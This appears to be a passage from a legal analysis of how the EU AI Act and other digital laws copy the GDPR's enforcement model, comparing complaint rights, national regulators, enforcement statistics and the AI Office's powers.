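Papakonstantinou and De Hert also object to what they call "state agencies' inflation". They ask whether Europe's response to digital technology should be a "highly structuralist, bureaucratic approach". In their discussion of brutality, they say that new bodies need money and staff, and that independent agencies may not fit a country's existing administration, so their employees can have trouble even "getting paid and insured". Belgium, for example, had relied on criminal sanctions, civil proceedings and a data protection authority without coercive powers, until the GDPR forced it to change.

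The objection is weaker for the AI Act, which lets countries give the new tasks to existing agencies. This means fewer agencies, but a company may still have to answer to several authorities applying different laws, and Graux and colleagues warn of parallel investigations and inconsistent remedies.

De Hert later came to see advantages in this overlap. In *EU cross-regime enforcement, redundancy and interdependence*, de Hert and Hajduk (2024) argue that it can strengthen the protection of fundamental rights. They use two ideas from the legal scholar Colin Scott. "Redundancy" means that if one regulator fails, another can step in. "Interdependence" means that regulators need each other's information, expertise and authority, and so must explain their actions to one another. Data protection authorities have too few resources to pursue every case, and de Hert and Hajduk think other authorities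 could fill some of the gaps.

Their main example is a 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice on Meta, the owner of Facebook. Germany's competition authority had found that Meta abused its dominant position through its terms for using personal data. The Court held that a competition authority may examine compliance with the GDPR when its own case requires it. The competition authority must follow any existing decision of the data protection authority on the same or similar terms, and consult that authority when in doubt. If the data protection authority does not object or reply within a reasonable time, the competition authority may continue on its own.

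De Hert and Hajduk admit that nothing guarantees better protection, and they call the risk of incoherence "the price for such hopes". They want data protection authorities to stay at the centre, because the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives them a special position. They also find the present rules on cooperation fragmented and vague, though they approve of a rule in the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive that bars the cybersecurity authority from fining a company for conduct that a data protection authority has already fined. They suggest adding another body in each country to coordinate the existing ones, but concede that this may seem counterintuitive.

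This qualifies De Hert's earlier position but does not reverse it. De Hert and Hajduk are partly making the best of a system from which they see "no practical retreat". In their best example, the German competition authority was useful because it had powers and expertise that data protection authorities lack. A close copy of a data protection authority would add staff but few new methods.

The hiring case is similar. A market surveillance authority can demand the tool's technical documentation and, under narrow conditions, its source code. Article 77 of the AI Act also gives authorities that protect fundamental rights access to the documentation. This access, which exists because the AI Act has its own product safety tools, could help a data protection authority investigate the applicant's complaint.

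### What the rejected applicant can expect

In 2021 the authors thought institutional mimesis might cause the most serious problems, because it raises public expectations. They worried that similar names would suggest that the bodies had similar aims. By 2022 they were more concerned with the bodies' powers. They write that people across Europe have learned from the GDPR that a state agency can listen to their complaints and fine offenders. A law that creates such an agency "but fails to equip it with similar powers" would resemble the GDPR without providing its benefits.

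Papakonstantinou and De Hert also cite the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, mentioning four of his requirements for workable law: rules should be minimally clear, free of contradictions, relatively constant and possible to obey. These requirements mainly help people who must follow the rules, such as the hiring company, and have little to do with disappointed complainants. The conflict over ethnicity data illustrates them better. They don't mention Fuller's requirement that officials apply the law as announced, which would fit their argument more closely.

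The rejected applicant makes it possible to test the argument, at least on paper. The applicant can complain under both laws, with different results:

| | GDPR, Arts. 77 and 78 | AI Act, Art. 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may complain | The person whose data the company uses | Any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach |
| Where | A data protection authority, for example where the person lives or works | The relevant market surveillance authority |
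| What the authority must do | Handle the complaint and report on its progress and outcome | Take the complaint into account in its surveillance work, under its own procedures |
| If the authority does not respond | The person can go to court after three months | The Act provides no remedy |
| If the authority rejects the complaint | The person can challenge the decision in court | The Act provides no remedy |

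More people can complain under the AI Act than under the GDPR, but the Act guarantees them less. It treats a complaint mainly as information about a possible breach, though national law may give the complainant more than the Act does.

Article 86, the right to an explanation, is more useful to the applicant. The GDPR's right to meaningful information about automated decisions applies most clearly where no human takes part, so it may not apply if a recruiter looks at the score and then rejects the applicant. Article 86 covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of a high-risk system's output, if the decision significantly affects the applicant and the applicant considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The company must then explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so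 here the AI Act fills a gap in the GDPR.

The applicant probably cannot use Article 86 before December 2027, because it depends on the high-risk classification. If the company refuses to explain, the applicant can complain under Article 85, with the weaknesses just described. Article 86 is also not among the duties whose breach carries the Act's 3 percent maximum fine, so the penalty is left to national law.

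Papakonstantinou and De Hert are right to expect a weaker complaint procedure under the AI Act, but they are wrong about where the weakness lies. Market surveillance authorities have strong powers, including the power to take a system off the market, but the applicant has no right to make them deal with the complaint. The applicant can still complain under the GDPR, and so is worse off only if they rely on the AI Act alone.

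The authors offer no evidence on whether people would make that mistake. Elsewhere they cite a 2019 survey in which more than two thirds of Europeans had heard of the GDPR, but that does not mean that people expect a market surveillance authority to work like a data protection authority. The risk of confusion is probably greatest where a country has made its data protection authority responsible for market surveillance too. An applicant there could send two complaints to the same office and have a right under EU law to hear the outcome of only one.

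### Imagination and protection

The authors' most general objection is that the GDPR's success may have "dulled" lawmakers' imagination. They write that lawmakers may build on earlier work but must at some point contribute something of their own. This is the weakest of their reasons, since a law's originality doesn't determine its quality. Their own account of the history of data protection also counts against it, because the GDPR, whose success they praise, is the product of almost fifty years of copying.

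Papakonstantinou and De Hert raise their last objection as a question for further research in the conclusion of their 2022 paper. They ask whether the GDPR's "unavoidably protective perspective" has a bad influence on Europe's approach to new technology. As evidence, they note in a footnote that only three of the draft AI Act's 85 articles contained measures to support innovation.

A count of articles shows little about a law's effects. Graux and colleagues provide better support. The Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI planned both an "ecosystem of trust", based on rules, and an "ecosystem of excellence", to promote AI. Graux and colleagues think the AI Act largely delivered the first but fell short on the second. They add that EU digital laws, taken together, may burden small European firms more than multinationals.

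Even so, it is doubtful that imitating the GDPR made the AI Act protective. Product safety law is protective too, and Papakonstantinou and De Hert themselves argue that lawmakers turn to the GDPR because they already want to protect people. The authors also accept that Europeans may prefer "a protective rather than a full-blown capitalist approach". If Europeans do, the GDPR's protective perspective is a reason to copy it.

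## What later scholars found about the copied enforcement model

Papakonstantinou and De Hert call the GDPR's success undisputed and object to copying it mainly because of the side effects. A more direct objection is that if the GDPR's own enforcement works badly, institutional mimesis would spread its faults to other laws.

### How the GDPR's enforcement works

A data protection authority can investigate a company, order it to change its practices, ban it from processing data and fine it. Under the one-stop shop, the authority of the country where a company has its main establishment leads cross-border cases. It sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which may object. If the authorities cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board issues a binding decision, which the lead authority must apply. The Board does not investigate or fine companies itself.

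Zhou's *From Data Processing to Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a dispute over Meta that went through all these steps. Shortly before the GDPR took effect in May 2018, Meta changed the terms of service for Facebook and Instagram. It argued that users who accepted the terms had a contract for a personalised service, so it could use their data for targeted advertising without asking for consent. The Irish authority, which leads on Meta, accepted this argument in a draft decision. Other authorities objected that accepting it would reduce the GDPR to "a pro forma instrument". The Board overruled the Irish authority, which fined Meta €390 million in January 2023.

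Zhou, a law student at Stanford when the paper appeared, takes the case as evidence that national authorities apply the GDPR inconsistently. But the Board did correct the inconsistency, though more than four years after Meta changed its terms.

### Evidence on the GDPR's results

GDPR enforcement has been very uneven. According to figures Zhou collects, authorities imposed 2,208 fines between May 2018 and May 2021, just over half of them in Germany, Spain and Italy. Seven authorities imposed fewer than ten each, including those of Ireland and Luxembourg, where many large American technology companies have their European headquarters. Resources also differ. The German authorities together had almost 1,200 staff, while those of Belgium, Croatia and Romania averaged 50. Relative to population, Germany still had roughly three times as many.

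Large fines may also have little effect. The Irish authority imposed almost €3 billion in fines between 2020 and October 2024, but by December 2024 companies had paid only about €18 million, or 0.6 percent. Companies don't have to pay an Irish fine until a court confirms it, and appeals delay confirmation. The low figure reflects Irish court procedure more than leniency by the authority, but the GDPR's model depends on national procedure.

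For *GDPR in practice* (2024), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) asked the authorities about their difficulties. Between June 2022 and June 2023, researchers held 70 interviews across all 27 member states, with up to three people at each authority: its head, an official responsible for cooperation, and one responsible for complaints, investigations or sanctions. Most of the problems interviewees described came directly or indirectly from a lack of resources. Newer authorities and those in smaller countries generally had the most trouble. FRA compared the results with its 2010 and 2014 reports and concluded that the gaps in money and staff had not narrowed enough.

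FRA's summary, *Lack of resources undermine EU data protection enforcement*, adds that authorities often have to put complaints ahead of their other tasks, and that the AI Act will give them more to do. FRA did not fact-check the interviews, and officials have an interest in saying they need more money. Still, the staffing figures support their claim, at least for the smaller authorities.

The campaign group noyb, which brings many complaints under the GDPR, is more critical. According to its *Data Protection Day*, only 1.3 percent of cases before the authorities end in a fine. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the other cases were unfounded or ended with the company correcting the problem. In noyb's survey of data protection professionals, 67.4 percent said a fine against their own company would make its decision-makers favour more compliance, and 61.5 percent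 said even fines against other organisations would influence their company. The survey covers what professionals expect to happen, not what companies did after a fine.

De Hert came to share part of this criticism. In 2024 he and Hajduk wrote that recent studies show that the lack of effective enforcement is the GDPR's "Achilles' heel", citing a January 2024 noyb report, *GDPR: A Culture of Non-Compliance*. The Commission was more positive in its second evaluation of the GDPR, also from 2024, and reported a "broad consensus" that the law had delivered important results "despite some challenges" (text as reproduced by EU Monitor).

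Both assessments can be right, because a law can change how companies handle data and inspire laws elsewhere while its enforcement remains slow and uneven. But lawmakers who copy the GDPR's institutions are copying the part of it that has worked least well.

### Which faults the AI Act could inherit

Several scholars have compared the enforcement of the GDPR and the AI Act without relying on the idea of mimesis. In *Enforcement Design Patterns in EU Law*, Söderlund and Larsson (2024) treat enforcement systems as "design patterns", or reusable solutions to a common problem. They distinguish a decentralised pattern, in which member states do most of the enforcing, from a centralised one at EU level, and stress that each has its own difficulties. They examine the AI Act as a case of largely decentralised enforcement and draw lessons for it from the GDPR. This makes the similarity between the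 two laws less remarkable, since decentralised enforcement is the norm in EU law.

Zhou expects the AI Act to repeat the GDPR's inconsistency because national authorities again do most of the enforcement, and countries may organise them very differently. Spain created a single new agency, while Finland proposed dividing the task among ten existing authorities, including those for energy and medicines. Zhou also points out that the EU had no guidelines on calculating fines under the AI Act, and that the Act does not require authorities to publish their decisions. In the GDPR's early years, authorities calculated even a company's turnover in different ways because they lacked similar guidance.

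Zhou sees one advantage in the AI Act's risk categories, which let authorities concentrate on the most dangerous systems. Data protection authorities, by contrast, must handle every case, even a bank's failure to delete a wrong phone number. But the categories also create work, because authorities must decide which systems belong in them.

The AI Act has no one-stop shop, and Zhou thinks this could make cross-border cases even more burdensome than under the GDPR. It could also prevent some of the GDPR's worst delays. Under Article 79 of the 2024 text, a market surveillance authority that finds a non-compliant system can restrict it in its own country if the company does not correct the problem, and must then inform the Commission and the other member states. If another country's authority objects within three months, the Commission decides whether the measure was justified (Article 81). A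 company therefore cannot choose a lenient regulator through the location of its headquarters, and one slow authority does not hold up the others. However, the company may have to deal with many authorities at once. The AI Act took this procedure from its other model, product safety law, and so avoided a known fault of the GDPR.

The AI Act also omits one of the GDPR's strengths. In *The Looming Enforcement Crisis in European Digital Policy* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), the legal scholars Simona Demková and Giovanni De Gregorio note that the EU's Court of Justice requires "complete independence" of data protection authorities, but no similar standard yet applies to market surveillance authorities under the AI Act. They find this troubling because these authorities will also receive complaints about fundamental rights.

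The gap in independence is narrower than they suggest. Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to act independently and impartially, but its protections against political influence are less detailed than the GDPR's. For sensitive uses such as policing, border control and the courts, Article 74(8) requires countries to appoint either a data protection authority or a body that meets equivalent conditions. The weaker standard therefore applies mainly to other uses, such as hiring, education and credit.

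Demková and De Gregorio want lawmakers to base any reform on the rule of law and the EU treaties, not only on practical lessons from the GDPR. They do not propose a new institution, but they set out questions for research, such as how courts should resolve conflicts between regulators.

### Scholars who adopted the idea of mimesis

Direct rebuttals of Papakonstantinou and De Hert are hard to find. The scholars who use the term "GDPR mimesis" mostly accept that EU lawmakers imitate the GDPR. If they disagree, it is about what is wrong with the result.

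De Hert's own 2023 chapter, *Post-GDPR lawmaking in the Digital Data Society*, is subtitled "mimesis without integration". Using case studies of laws under the EU's data strategy, De Hert argues that new laws need careful integration with the GDPR's principles and rules, and warns that the boundaries of data protection law cannot function properly without it. In 2021, Papakonstantinou and De Hert had instead wanted each new initiative to be original. The later advice is more useful to a company that has to obey both the GDPR and the new laws, because it addresses conflicts between them that originality would leave in place or make worse.

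Fiorentini asks whether the GDPR's system of governance suits three later data laws: the Data Governance Act, the Data Act and the European Health Data Space Regulation. She compares their institutions with the GDPR's and expects "similar – if not worse" problems. She proposes a European Data Agency to make countries apply the laws consistently. She also wants procedural reforms to improve cooperation between sectors and fix the GDPR's own system.

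Of the works that use the term, Fiorentini's makes the clearest case that copying the institutions does harm. But she predicts that harm from the design of the laws, two of which are very recent, and she does not cover the AI Act. Her remedy would also add an agency, which Papakonstantinou and De Hert would probably dislike, since they complain about "state agencies' inflation".

### A survey of 27 countries

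The most extensive research that builds on Papakonstantinou and De Hert is *The Decentralisation of EU Digital Regulation*, by Ribera Martínez and Calderón Argüello, two legal researchers in Spain. They collected the measures that all 27 member states had adopted or proposed to implement four EU laws: the Digital Markets Act, the Digital Services Act, the AI Act and the 2019 Platform-to-Business Regulation, which protects businesses that sell through online platforms. They last updated the list in March 2026.

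Ribera Martínez and Calderón Argüello test the idea of EU law brutality but take GDPR mimesis as given. They write that the AI Act builds on the "GDPR blueprint" even though no older law had set a path for it. They overlook product safety law, which supplied the Act's market surveillance authorities. They are also inconsistent about the Digital Markets Act. They first present its "gatekeepers" and "business users" as an example of imitation, but later say that the law departs from GDPR mimesis.

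Papakonstantinou and De Hert measured "brutality" by counting the national laws that each EU law had affected. Across the four EU laws, they report at least five affected national laws in every member state, and far more in Germany, France and the Czech Republic. The Digital Services Act affected more national laws than the Digital Markets Act. They attribute this partly to its broader scope and partly to enforcement, since it relies heavily on national authorities while the Commission enforces the Digital Markets Act itself.

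These counts are less reliable than they look. The study's annex lists only one affected law for Croatia and one for Lithuania, which contradicts the minimum of five. Most of the Czech total comes from a bill that had not yet passed. The French total for the Platform-to-Business Regulation includes measures on the veterinary profession, evidently because France implemented the regulation in a statute covering many unrelated matters. The 35 German laws listed for the Digital Services Act include rules on animal feed and estate agents, and many of these changes were probably just updated cross-references, which are too minor to be called brutal.

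Ribera Martínez and Calderón Argüello also looked at the effect on legal concepts, which is closer to what Papakonstantinou and De Hert mean by brutality. They found this effect "broadly modest", as countries added new concepts to their law but did not change existing ones. They still conclude that the EU acted with "deliberate indifference" to national law. Their data cannot show what lawmakers intended, and the finding on concepts suggests that national legal systems absorbed the new rules fairly easily.

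For the AI Act, they report that only 7 of the 27 countries had formally approved implementing legislation. The entries in their annex suggest this breakdown:

| Status in the annex, March 2026 | Number | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Measure adopted | 7 | Austria, Denmark, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Spain |
| Draft law | 9 | Bulgaria, Czech Republic, Finland, Germany, Luxembourg, Poland, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia |
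| Other official steps only | 4 | France, Hungary, Ireland, Portugal |
| None | 7 | Belgium, Croatia, Cyprus, Estonia, Greece, Netherlands, Sweden |

Even seven is too high a count, because it includes an Austrian measure from February 2024 and a Spanish one from August 2023, both from before the EU adopted the AI Act. However, a country can name its authorities without passing a full implementing law, as Ireland and Portugal did.

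The annex lists 17 national laws in six countries that the AI Act has affected or would affect under pending bills. That is about half the number for the Digital Services Act in Germany alone. Ribera Martínez and Calderón Argüello attribute the difference to the AI Act's recent adoption. Another possible reason is that countries could give the new work to their existing market surveillance authorities. Either way, there is little evidence so far that the AI Act has been brutal to national legal systems.

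Ribera Martínez and Calderón Argüello also find that countries implement EU digital laws selectively. National measures for the Digital Services Act are most detailed on powers to punish. For the AI Act, countries have paid most attention to market surveillance authorities, and much less to fundamental rights impact assessments, the monitoring of products after sale, and the involvement of civil society. They think this neglect could "hollow out" the laws. But a subject's absence from national law is weak evidence of neglect, because an EU regulation applies directly. A country need not repeat the duty to carry out an impact assessment in its own legislation, but the AI Act does require it to set rules on penalties.

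Their third and most persuasive finding is that much of the practical work returns to the member states whatever system the EU chooses, and that they organise it differently. Even for the centrally enforced Digital Markets Act, 21 countries adopted or proposed national measures. The AI Act has more layers than the Digital Services Act, because private certification bodies sit below the national authorities and may subcontract part of their work. The Commission opened proceedings against 13 countries for failing to implement the Digital Services Act properly, and took five of them to court. It had opened none over the AI Act, although several countries had not named their market surveillance authorities.

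Ribera Martínez and Calderón Argüello call the GDPR's combination of national authorities and an EU board "wholly unsuitable" for effective enforcement. They want lawmakers to consider the differences between national systems when drafting a law and to create stronger means of coordination, rather than simply move more power to Brussels.

### The AI Office

The AI Act departs most clearly from the GDPR in its treatment of general-purpose models. Article 88 gives the Commission, acting through its AI Office, exclusive power to enforce the rules for companies that provide these models. National authorities can ask the Commission to act but cannot enforce the rules themselves. No EU body has comparable powers over companies under the GDPR.

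The departure seems to have been deliberate. According to Table.Media's *Digital supervisory regime pay up please* (2022), Parliament, the Council and the Commission looked for alternatives to national enforcement in the Digital Markets Act, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act because they had seen its shortcomings under the GDPR. The GDPR thus influenced these laws partly as a warning. Papakonstantinou and De Hert miss this kind of influence because they test only for resemblance.

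In October 2023 Hajduk, in *AI Act and GDPR*, analysed Parliament's version of the Act, which planned a different AI Office. It would have had representatives from every member state and mainly advised and coordinated, making it much closer to the European Data Protection Board. In the final Act, lawmakers kept a separate AI Board for coordination and gave the name "AI Office" to a part of the Commission with enforcement powers. The Act also provides for two advisory groups that the GDPR does not have. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026), a note from the European Parliament's research service (EPRS), describes a scientific panel that advises the AI Office and, at their request, national authorities, and a forum of companies, researchers and civil society groups.

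The AI Office's exclusive powers cover only part of the AI Act. If a company builds a hiring tool on another company's model, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the tool. If the same company develops both, Article 75 gives the AI Office powers over the tool as well. Most high-risk systems therefore remain with national authorities, where the GDPR's problems with uneven funding, staffing and procedures could return.

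Zhou expects central enforcement to avoid inconsistency for general-purpose models, since only one authority decides. That is plausible, but enforcement could still be slow or lenient. Ireland's data protection authority became a bottleneck under the GDPR because it had to handle many of the largest cases with limited resources. The AI Office has to supervise every major model provider in the EU market, so it could face the same problem, and no other authority could take over.
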